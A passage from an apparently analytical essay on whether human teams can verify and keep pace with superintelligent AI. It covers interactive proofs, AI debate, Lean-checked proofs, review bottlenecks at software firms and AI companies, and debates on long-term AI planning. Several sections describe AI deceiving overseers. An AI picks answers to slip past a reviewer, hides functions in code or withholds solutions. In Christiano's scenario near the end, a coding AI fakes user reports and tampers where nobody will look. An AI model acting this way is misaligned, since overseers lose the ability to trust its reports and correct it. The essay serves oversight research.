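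The theorem builds on a method by Carsten Lund and colleagues, which can also show that the 100-variable puzzle has no solution. With 1 standing for true and 0 for false, the 400 rules become a polynomial that equals 1 for a solution and 0 for any other combination. The puzzle has no solution if the polynomial adds up to 0 over all 10³⁰ combinations. The checker can't compute that sum, but it can question the prover about it. All the arithmetic wraps round at a prime number larger than 2¹⁰⁰, as hours wrap round at 12.

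1. The prover claims that the total is 0.
2. The prover leaves the first variable open, adds up over all the others, and sends the resulting polynomial in that one variable. The checker confirms that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total.
3. The checker replaces the first variable with a random number. The polynomial's value there becomes the new claimed total, and the prover goes on to the second variable.
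4. After 100 rounds no variables are left. The checker works out the original polynomial at the 100 random numbers and compares the result with the last claim.

If the first total is false, the prover has to send a false polynomial in the first round to match it. A false polynomial can agree with the true one at no more than 400 numbers, so a random number almost certainly leaves the prover with another false total to defend. The last false claim is about a single value, which the checker can calculate. The prover's chance of avoiding detection is below one in 10²⁵.

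A judge with a laptop could therefore check claims far too hard for the judge to settle alone. But an honest prover using this method may have to do the 10³⁰ additions, and even a superintelligence would have finite computing power. So although the theorem guarantees that no AI could reliably fool the judge, a real AI might be unable to convince the judge of some truths.

### Debate with human judges

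These protocols need an exact question and a checker who follows the rules without making mistakes. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei tried to extend the idea to human judges. In their proposal, two AIs defend opposing answers and criticise each other's arguments, and a person decides who won. The researchers hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie.

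Suppose one AI reports the result of a million-step calculation and a second AI says it is wrong. The second AI asks for the value at the halfway point. If that value is wrong, the first half contains an error, and if it is right, the second half does. After 20 halvings a single step remains, and the judge checks only that step. Irving and colleagues showed that with perfect debaters, a judge with limited time could settle any question in PSPACE, while a judge who reads one argument could settle those in NP. They also ran a small experiment with an image classifier as the judge. It recognised 59.4 percent of handwritten digits from six pixels, but 88.9 percent when two AIs arguing for different digits chose the pixels.

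Beth Barnes and Christiano described the main theoretical obstacle in 2020 and called it the problem of obfuscated arguments. The halving trick works only if the honest debater can tell which half contains the error. A dishonest debater might build an argument of 1,000 plausible steps, one of them wrong, without either side knowing which. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is false but can only guess which step is wrong. A random guess would find the error one time in 1,000, and the other 999 times the judge would see the challenged step hold up.

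Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a partial remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One AI divides its claim into smaller claims, and the other gives a probability for each instead of having to name the wrong one. The first AI then chooses an estimate to dispute, and the process repeats on that smaller claim. The honest side can win with about as much computing power as its opponent. This holds only if the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny differences in the probabilities, and nobody has shown how many real arguments meet that condition.

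Experiments give debate some support. Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had people judge claims about COVID-19 after either a debate between two AIs or a conversation with one AI adviser. Debate improved accuracy by about 10 percent overall over the single adviser, and by more among people who began with mainstream beliefs than among sceptics. But human experts already knew which claims were true, so the study gives little evidence on whether debate would help people judge an AI that knows more than anyone.

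In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) estimated how often weaker AI systems could successfully oversee an AI system rated 400 Elo points higher. The estimate was 51.7 percent in a debate game but only 9 to 14 percent in three other games, one of which involved finding backdoors in code. Oversight succeeded less often as the stronger system improved. In the graph protocol, a bluffer's odds never improve, however capable it is, so these results suggest that oversight by judgement lacks the protection of a fixed mathematical test. The number of claims, true or false, may also sway human judges, as it seemed to in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments.

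### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematics is where people have gone furthest in checking answers they couldn't have found, but ordinary proofs still need expert readers. In February 2026, AI companies attempted ten unpublished research problems in a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) noted that correctness was hard to establish without expert review, and experts disagreed about one of Google DeepMind's proofs.

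Lean, a programming language, avoids such disagreements. An author writes the statement and the proof as code, and a small program called the kernel confirms that each step follows from the axioms. Readers have to trust the kernel but not the author. The mathematician Terence Tao told Live Science (*Proof by intimidation*) that requiring AI to write in such a language would in principle solve most of the problem of convincing but wrong proofs.

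The kernel can have bugs, and Lean has had at least one that affected its soundness. Programmers have therefore written several versions of the kernel in different languages, because two versions are unlikely to share a bug (*Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Hindustan Times).

The largest test so far came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked on it with Anthropic's model Claude for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, which would take someone more than five years to read at one line every ten seconds without sleeping. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes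 how volunteers with computers certified it in a day. Two of the checkers they used have formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

Alpöge doesn't yet understand all of the argument. He says he released it before mastering "a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics" (Mint, *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute awards its million-dollar prize for a solution to the Riemann Hypothesis only after the solution has been published, at least two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it.

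Translating a proof into Lean used to take people years, but AI has made it much faster. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had a five-year grant to lead a translation of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In August 2026 dozens of Claude agents did it in 11 days, and Buzzard compiled the code himself, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions with which any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can verify their own papers. Assisted humans are therefore better than unaided ones at checking proofs with Lean.

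### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 families of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and most results took about three hours of computation at the level of ChatGPT Pro, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

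Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results have a Lean version. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, says that around 45 percent of the papers came with some Lean code. It warns that AI-written code needs several tests before anyone relies on it, and says that nobody had done them systematically for this release by 12 November. The share that outsiders have fully confirmed is therefore lower than either figure.

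OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts one day after publication because a sign error in one invalidated all three. None of them had a Lean version. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI says it found the error in an internal audit, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing some proofs and correcting some claims.

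Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but expects some of the unformalised proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field and found seven that seemed relevant, only one of which was formally verified.

Experts have made more progress in understanding some of the results than others. Number theorists soon began to work through a proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", a weaker form of the full conjecture. One of them, Alexander Dunn, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). A proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, has been harder to understand. In late November, the number theorist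 Dongryul Kim said that the result had simplified his own work but that he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof, which nobody had yet verified (Financial Times, relayed in 72news.ru's *FT* (2026)).

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions, came with a Lean certificate. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for much of her career, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) recounts that she asked OpenAI's model Astra to state some of the main claims, which it assembled from passages all over the paper. She can use Lean to check that the theorem holds, but she needs another kind of tool to learn why it does.

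### Checking what the theorem says

Lean checks whether a proof is valid, but not whether the statement being proved expresses what its author meant. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that a bridge holds every load up to 40 tonnes, but the code describes loads that are both above 40 tonnes and below 30. No such loads exist, so Lean would accept a trivial proof, and the bridge could still collapse. Some of Lean's conventions are also easy to misread. For example, 3 − 5 equals 0 if 3 and 5 are natural numbers.

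The volunteers who certified the Riemann proof therefore checked the statement separately. Experts had already vetted a formal version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that version. A new question has no vetted statement, so somebody has to write one and check that every definition in it means what it should.

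A related difficulty arose with OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Anders Hansen and colleagues at Cambridge found that the Lean proof, which a computer can check, doesn't match the written one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean proof probably does solve the problem, but mathematicians who read the written proof may be studying an argument that no computer has checked.

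A statement is usually far shorter than its proof, so people can check the statement even when they can't follow the proof. For OpenAI's result on Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, five physicists confirmed that the Lean code matched the first part of the official problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes them as saying "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

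### Where checking stops

Many questions have no agreed test of a right answer. Two people who agree on every fact about a transport plan may still disagree about whether it is a good one. Even in mathematics, Lean can check only whether a proof is valid, not whether the theorem is new or worth proving. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August 2026, included a Lean certificate for each result, but experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used existing ideas without proper credit.

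For other questions, the test exists but takes too long. An AI might propose a drug to prevent dementia in people who start taking it at 40, and doctors would need decades to find out whether it worked. They could check the chemistry and run short trials in the meantime, but those would test only some of the ways the drug could fail.

A stronger mind can also choose its answers to suit the judge. Suppose a reviewer accepts only one bad answer in 1,000. An AI with a good model of the reviewer could test 5,000 bad answers on that model, and it would have a better than 99 percent chance of finding at least one that the reviewer would accept. A low error rate on ordinary answers is therefore little protection against answers selected to pass. The secret coin defeats this strategy because the prover can't rehearse against a toss that hasn't happened yet. The strategy also fails against a checker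 that provably never accepts a false proof.

Even a perfect check covers only the property it tests. If a puzzle has a million solutions, the AI decides which one people get. The choice hardly matters for a puzzle, but a computer program could pass every test of what it should do and still contain a hidden function that nobody thought to forbid.

### The bound on results

Where a cheap and reliable check exists, it limits how far a superintelligence can get ahead in results. Suppose the AI can find right answers to a share *a* of the questions and gives people checkable evidence for a share *s* of those answers. If the check accepts all good evidence and rejects everything else, then

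team's share of verified right answers ≥ *a* × *s*.

If the AI can answer 90 questions in 100 and gives evidence the team can check each time, the team also answers at least 90 and loses only the time spent checking. The team doesn't need skill at deciding when to override the AI, because it accepts only the answers that pass the check. Unlike in the inclusion argument, the team also doesn't need to trust the AI to be honest, because a false answer fails the check. People can then try the question themselves.

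The bound depends on what the AI hands over. If it supplies evidence for half of its answers, the team can count on only 45, and if it supplies none, the team has only what it can find alone. Checking can't show that an undisclosed answer exists, so people may be unable to tell whether an AI failed to solve a problem or solved it and withheld the answer. Developers can withhold answers too. OpenAI announced its Yang–Mills result on 26 October 2026, but its committee did not declare itself satisfied until 10 November. Until the committee released the Lean code, outside mathematicians had nothing to run through a checker.

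## Human time as the limit on a team's speed

A team that can check a superintelligence's answers can match its results with some extra time. A single puzzle may take an extra hour. On a project with thousands of steps, where people have to read, decide or approve along the way, the time they take can determine how far behind the team finishes.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a job they can share, so the rest of the job limits the total gain. The same arithmetic applies to a project that people hand partly to AI. Suppose people without AI would need 100 weeks for it. Let *w* be the share of that time they would spend waiting on the world, for experiments to run or concrete to set. Let *h* be the share that still needs human attention when a team uses AI, and *s* the factor by which AI speeds up everything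 else. An AI working alone also does the human part at its own speed, so

speed-up of AI alone = 1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*)

speed-up of the team = 1 / (*w* + *h* + (1 − *w* − *h*)/*s*).

The table sets the human share at 5 percent.

| AI's speed-up, *s* | AI alone, 20% waiting | Team, 20% waiting | AI alone, no waiting | Team, no waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 10 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 100 | 16.8 |
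| No limit | 5 | 4 | No limit | 20 |

With 20 percent waiting, even an extremely fast AI needs 20 weeks, and the team needs 25. In general, the team takes at most 1 + *h*/*w* times as long as the AI, which is 1.25 times here. Delays in the outside world therefore limit the gap, and human review widens it. Without waiting, the ratio has no limit, because the AI's time can approach zero while the team still needs five weeks.

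The delay never exceeds those five weeks, which may hardly matter for a single bridge, but it matters much more in a series of projects that each build on the last. At a hundredfold speed-up with no waiting, the AI could finish 52 of these projects in a year and the team eight.

The formulas assume that both sides produce equally good work and that waiting, human attention and AI work happen one after another. Teams can often finish sooner by overlapping these. If people read the results of one experiment while the next is running, their five weeks may fit inside the 20 weeks of waiting, and the team finishes almost as soon as the AI. But a team can also take longer than the formulas predict when people are slow to reply. If an agent sends a question at six in the evening, a person may not give the five-minute answer until nine the next morning, which adds 15 hours to the project.

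### Delays that intelligence can't shorten

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggests describing this kind of limit more generally, in terms of the "marginal returns to intelligence", as economists do with the returns to labour or land. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) quotes the 2024 essay in which he proposes this. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots, and Amodei asks what would similarly limit the gains from more intelligence once intelligence is abundant.

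Waiting time may be one limit on how fast both a human team and a superintelligence can work. A wheat breeder has to wait for winter to learn how a new variety copes with it, and so would a superintelligence growing the same wheat.

Intelligence can still reduce the number of slow experiments a team has to wait for. King describes Adam, a robot of the 2000s that studied yeast genes. It chose experiments that would separate competing hypotheses and ran them itself. Adam had to wait for the yeast to grow, but it needed fewer rounds of experiments because it chose them well.

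This kind of planning helps the team too, but it helps an AI alone more. Suppose better planning cuts the waiting for both from 20 percent of the original project to 4 percent. The limit on the AI's speed-up rises from 5 to 25, while the team's rises from 4 to only about 11. At those limits, the team goes from taking 1.25 times as long as the AI to taking 2.25 times as long. A lasting bound on the gap therefore has to come from delays that planning cannot avoid.

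Narayanan and Kapoor's view that speed seldom matters outside games like chess is convincing for projects with long, unavoidable waits. In the first example, an AI a million times faster than people would finish only five weeks before the team. The view is less convincing for software and mathematics, where there may be little to wait for. Few programmers need quick reactions, but a company whose AI does a year's programming in a week has a large advantage over a company that needs two months for the same work.

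### Tools and agents

How much human time a project needs depends partly on how people use AI. A *tool AI* only supplies information, such as a prediction, and a person approves and carries out every action. An *agent AI* acts by itself. The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools with human operators will lose to agents because they will be less efficient, less valuable and less intelligent.

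The first two claims follow from the formula, since an operator adds human time to every action. Gwern bases the third, more surprising claim on the idea that all problems are problems of choosing actions. Deciding which data to learn from, what to look up or how long to think is also an action, so a system that learns to act well can also learn to think better. A tool has to leave more of those choices to its operator.

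Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist, replied that tools and agents specialise more than they compete. He thinks it is hard to find a better way to turn computing power into intelligence than training a model to predict a fixed body of data. Developers can then add a light layer that makes the model act as a chatbot or an agent. He estimated that the predictive part took 99.9 percent of the computation in models like GPT-3.5. He doesn't deny that agents are useful or claim that tools alone would bring the same economic benefits.

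Barak's reply answers the claim about intelligence well, although his estimate describes an old generation of models, and developers have since relied much more on training by trial and error. His reply does not address the claim about efficiency. Even if a non-agentic model holds nearly all the intelligence, an agent built on that model can use it without waiting for an operator.

Some researchers would accept the wait, mainly for safety reasons. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a non-agentic "Scientist AI" that explains observations and estimates probabilities. They argue that scientists could use its predictions to design experiments without an agent. A team that did this would leave more of the work to humans, and the formula gives the added time.

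### Many copies of one worker

Software is easy to copy, so a strong AI is unlikely to work as a single mind. *The Adolescence of Technology* repeats Amodei's 2024 definition of powerful AI, which includes millions of instances running at 10 to 100 times human speed. King expects thousands of AI scientists to be able to work together on one problem. Bengio and colleagues think parallel copies and fast communication could make an AI superior to people even if it only imitated human ways of thinking.

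Large groups are hard to coordinate because many pairs of people might need to talk: 45 pairs in a group of ten, and 499,500 in a group of 1,000. Reading also takes people longer. Someone who reads 240 words a minute needs about seven hours for a 100,000-word report, while a language model can process it in minutes. Copies of a model also start with the same training, so a new copy needs little introduction to how the others work. But copies tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right.

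A team can also run many copies of an AI, so it can match a superintelligent AI in numbers, but it falls behind when every copy needs some of a person's time. If a reviewer takes six minutes to check what an agent produces in an hour, one reviewer can keep up with ten agents, and a team with 1,000 agents needs 100 reviewers. With fewer, either the agents wait or some of their work goes unchecked.

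### Review at a software company

The company in the largest of the 2026 studies let much of the work go unread. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a medium-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their output of *pull requests* within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. The researchers had records of 196,212 pull requests and logs of who used AI tools and when. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

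Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. Some of that rise may have had other causes, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same month. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold gain. The researchers did not randomly assign developers to use AI, and the estimate varies with the statistical method, so it is more certain that AI use raised output than by how much.

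Reviewers could not keep up. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

By these figures, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Each person seems to have done about the same amount of careful reading while the amount of code to read kept growing.

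This did the company no obvious harm. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and AI-written changes were not followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. That is some evidence that much of the lost review had added little. But reversals are a crude measure, and He and colleagues warn that they could miss outages, security flaws and code that later becomes hard to maintain.

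Other software projects show a similar strain. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code with fewer human review comments per line. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8 percent more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. He et al. found no extra rounds at their company, but AI-written changes there took about 20 percent longer to get from first human review to acceptance.

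### What AI companies report about themselves

AI companies are the heaviest users of AI in research, and most of what outsiders know about their work comes from the companies themselves. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May, and that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI had raised their output about fourfold, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

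Anthropic predicts that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, this has already happened inside the company, which calls it a textbook example of Amdahl's law. Anthropic has responded partly by having another Claude read every change. A retrospective test suggested that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website.

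Anthropic later estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. By Anthropic's definition, Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Anthropic used its own models to judge how much Claude led. The estimate doesn't measure how much time the supervisor spent, and Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can approve a result under this definition without understanding it.

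In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built what it calls an automated research intern. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* defines this as a system that completes well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The article adds that OpenAI's figures measure how much work it hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that a person still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

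That last figure is the closest thing in these reports to a measurement of *h*, but it counts interventions, not minutes. The team's maximum speed-up on a six-hour task is 72 if a person spends five minutes on it, but only 6 if the person spends an hour. If a company published the minutes, outsiders would know much more about how far human time limits its speed.

### Research without a researcher

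Anthropic says people still have an advantage in choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. Its experiments suggest this advantage is shrinking. In one, Claude agents worked on how a weaker AI model could supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the performance gap closed between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in a combined 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the solution did not carry over well to full-scale models.

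Anthropic also looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a poor choice, and asked several models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 51 percent in November. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, the test can't show that Claude has better judgement overall.

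In an independent test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents less structure. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model credit, and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

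They rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Yet the agents had done all the engineering themselves, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashed machines. Of the 11 researchers who answered a survey by Kirgis and colleagues beforehand, 9 had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The failures were mostly errors of judgement. Within ten hours, both agents had given up their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats and carried on. Both used less than half of their model budgets and handed in papers over the page limit. A second system, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, repeated nearly all of these mistakes on one of the questions.

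Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading and had already answered the question their own way. Kapoor and Narayanan co-wrote the study, so it is not independent of the debate about their thesis. Stronger models have appeared since. A researcher might have rescued the project by spending an hour a day telling an agent not to drop a promising idea, but the experiment did not test this because it had no group of people working with the same agents.

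The AI reviewers had noticed many of the weaknesses that the human experts found most serious, but they listed these among many minor complaints, and the agents gave all the complaints similar weight. A person might therefore need quite little time to supply what was missing, for example by telling the agent which criticism meant it should start again.

### Improving together

A team could be faster than an AI alone if a few hours of human judgement can save weeks of wasted work. Researchers at Meta similarly argue in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) that having AI improve itself without people is neither the fastest nor the safest route to superintelligence. They want developers to build AI that is good at doing research with people, so that each makes the other more capable.

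Under Amdahl's law, a team could be faster than an AI alone if human guidance prevents enough failed attempts. Suppose an AI alone has to attempt a project *m* times because it chooses poor approaches, while a team with human guidance succeeds the first time. If waiting has a 20 percent share, human work has a 5 percent share and the AI is very fast, the team is quicker when *m* is above 1.25. Avoiding even a few failures would save more time than the human work adds, since each failure means more waiting.

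With no waiting, the team is faster at a tenfold speed-up if *m* is above 1.45, but at a hundredfold speed-up *m* has to be almost 6. As AI gets faster, failed attempts take less time, so human guidance has to prevent more of them to be worth the delay. Co-improvement could therefore be the fastest method today but not later, and this would change first in fields that involve little waiting. However, an AI can rely on repeated attempts only if it can recognise a success. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, the agents never produced a paper that showed whether their reviewers could do this.

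Even where guidance no longer saves time, people may want to keep a say in the work, but a fast AI would leave them little time for it. Suppose the AI does in one hour what would take people 1,000 hours. If a person then needs 50 hours to understand the result, those hours are only 5 percent of the original work time but nearly all of the time the team now needs. To keep the person's part to a tenth of the total, they would have to finish in about seven minutes, which is enough time to run a proof through a checker or choose between two summaries, but not to understand six months of full-time work.

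A team under pressure to go faster can easily start approving work without understanding it, as many reviewers at He and colleagues' company seem to have done. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who says that researchers are losing "the ability and the will to take true ownership" of work that models drive, and that he barely looks at raw code. They also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library understood it less well than those who learned it without AI.

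Their remedy is a *comprehension audit*. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research and question the people responsible for it for perhaps 90 minutes. Those people would have to explain the work without AI help. If they couldn't, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until somebody understood it. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme for overseeing the leading AI companies that requires this.

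Auditing a sample of projects takes little human time, because the number of meetings doesn't have to grow with the amount of AI work. If the responsible people fail to understand a quarter of the projects, auditing 17 at random has a 99 percent chance of finding at least one such case. The threat of an audit might also make people read more carefully. But if only one project in 10,000 is dangerous, 17 audits have less than a 0.2 percent chance of including it. The audits could show that people generally understood the work, yet miss a dangerous project that someone approved without understanding it.

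## Long-term strategy, resources and power

Auditors can check whether people understand the research they approve, but someone still has to decide which research to do. Companies and governments make such choices over years, against rivals who react to them. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), Barak and Edelman argued that superior intelligence would bring little advantage in these long-term decisions.

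### Two rival companies

Barak and Edelman imagine two competing companies, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. They doubt that the all-AI company would have much of a lead.

Barak and Edelman sort AI systems by how far ahead their goals reach. A short-term goal produces work that people can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design or a choice of shares for next week. A long-term goal, such as raising a country's output over a generation, takes years of planning around many other people, and nobody can be confident the plan is good until they have tried it. Their short-term category includes systems that act as well as advise, such as those that drive cars or trade shares, so it is much wider than tool AI.

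Barak and Edelman accept for the sake of argument that somebody will build a powerful AI with long-term goals. To take control of the world, it would have to overcome future people who have AI with short-term goals. They think it could succeed only if short-term AI were far inferior in several key fields, so that anyone who relied on it fell badly behind.

A reader commented on the essay that good engineers and scientists also need long-term plans. The mathematician Richard Hamilton, for example, outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, but nobody could be sure it would work until Grigori Perelman completed the proof. Many politicians, by contrast, look no further than the next election. If the reader is right, AI will need some skill at long-term planning even to be a first-rate engineer, and the two kinds of AI will be harder to separate than the essay suggests.

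### Does intelligence help with planning far ahead?

Barak and Edelman's central claim is that extra intelligence helps less the further ahead one plans. They expect business and politics to be chaotic, much like the weather, because their outcomes depend on many people who are hard to predict. An elaborate plan of moves and countermoves can work in chess, but in business something unforeseen would soon upset it.

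Barak and Edelman also cite Swedish army entrance tests. Men who went on to run companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, and members of parliament about 0.7. Doctors had scored about 1.2, although the chief executives earned three times as much. They argue that if fast processing of information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent of scorers.

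Paul Christiano, who helped propose AI debate, thought this was the weakest part of the essay. He pointed out in the comments that executives also need experience and abilities that such tests measure poorly, and that companies don't choose executives perfectly. Edelman agreed that it might be the weakest point. The Swedish scores also rise with company size, from about 0.4 standard deviations above average at firms with 10 to 24 employees to 0.85 at the largest.

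An invented example shows how little we can infer from the average. Suppose aptitude for running a large company has a correlation of 0.25 with test scores and otherwise depends on unrelated traits. If companies always hired the best person in 1,000, their executives would average about 0.84 standard deviations above the mean on the test, much like the Swedish ones. An AI that was 20 standard deviations above the mean on the test but average in every other trait would have an aptitude 5 standard deviations above the mean, a level that about one person in 3.5 million reaches. This assumes that the benefit of higher scores continues far beyond the human range, which Barak and Edelman doubt. We can't settle this with the Swedish data, which cover only humans.

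Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, objected to the comparison with the weather because weather keeps returning to its seasonal average, while wealth and technology have kept growing. A planner who can't predict the next decade can still expect money and better technology to be useful in it. Barak answered that fairly simple rules best capture the predictable part of such growth, and that the rest is noise in the long run. Kosoy replied that slow and fast processes run at the same time, so a planner can start from the slow ones and work back to what to do now.

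A long-term lead also doesn't require long-term predictions. Suppose two companies revise their plans every month, and one grows by 1.5 percent a month because it makes better decisions, while the other grows by 1 percent. After ten years the first is about 1.8 times as large as the second, even if neither looked more than a month ahead. Barak and Edelman could accept this, because monthly decisions are the kind of work they expect short-term AI to help with. If the human-led company can buy equally good advice, it will grow just as fast.

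### Getting the skills as tools

Barak and Edelman's other claims are mostly about whether developers can produce powerful short-term AI. One is that people might extract useful parts from a system with long-term goals. They note that the chess engine Stockfish borrowed ideas from AlphaZero and later beat engines trained by reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards). Christiano didn't find the example convincing. Edelman agreed that extraction would probably be extremely hard, and Barak suggested it might be unnecessary if developers trained systems on short-term goals from the start.

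They give two reasons to expect such training. First, an AI learns very slowly from rewards that arrive only at the end of a long task, because few attempts get that far. Second, predicting the next word gives immediate feedback on an enormous amount of text. Barak and Edelman say an average worker would need 5 million years to read a trillion *tokens*, the word fragments that language models process, but at their own rate of 2 million tokens a year it would take 500,000 years.

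An AI trained this way could still develop long-term goals, but Barak and Edelman think it would do so reliably only if those goals helped it in training. They imagine an AI that writes programs and later also writes the tests for them. It could write one faulty test, accepting a low score now to get easy high scores later. But if its training scored each task separately, it would never have gained from such a sacrifice.

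They also doubt that an AI could keep improving itself just by rewriting its code. If performance depends mainly on data and computing power, the AI will soon need more hardware. Christiano accepted that such limits exist but thought they were too distant to matter. He estimated conservatively that doubling the research effort cuts the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of four.

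Some of this is now out of date. When Barak and Edelman wrote, reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games and other simple settings. Developers have since used it much more, and AI agents can now complete software tasks that take people many hours. But a company's strategy may take years, and practice on tasks that long could remain slow. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars needed more than two decades of learning on real roads, whereas AlphaZero needed only a few hours of play against itself. They expect AI to need experiments on real people and organisations to advance some kinds of knowledge, and societies limit those experiments because mistakes can have serious consequences.

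### Christiano's main objection

Christiano agreed that AI would probably have its greatest advantage in short, well-defined work, and he shared the doubt that an AI would outwit humanity with a plan people couldn't understand. His main objection was that powerful AIs could end up with long-term goals even if nobody wanted to use them for long-term planning. He described two ways this might happen.

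The first starts with a company that trains an AI to write code. The company could judge the code by reading it, but it will usually learn more by running the code and watching the results for an hour. This rewards good code, but also code that hides its faults, for instance by faking user reports. Suppose the company discovers some of this tampering weeks later and trains the AI not to do it. The AI may learn to be honest, or to tamper only in ways that nobody will ever discover, which requires it to care about what happens long after the hour is over. Christiano guessed that there was a 40 percent chance of a significant problem of this kind if developers kept using roughly the methods of 2022.

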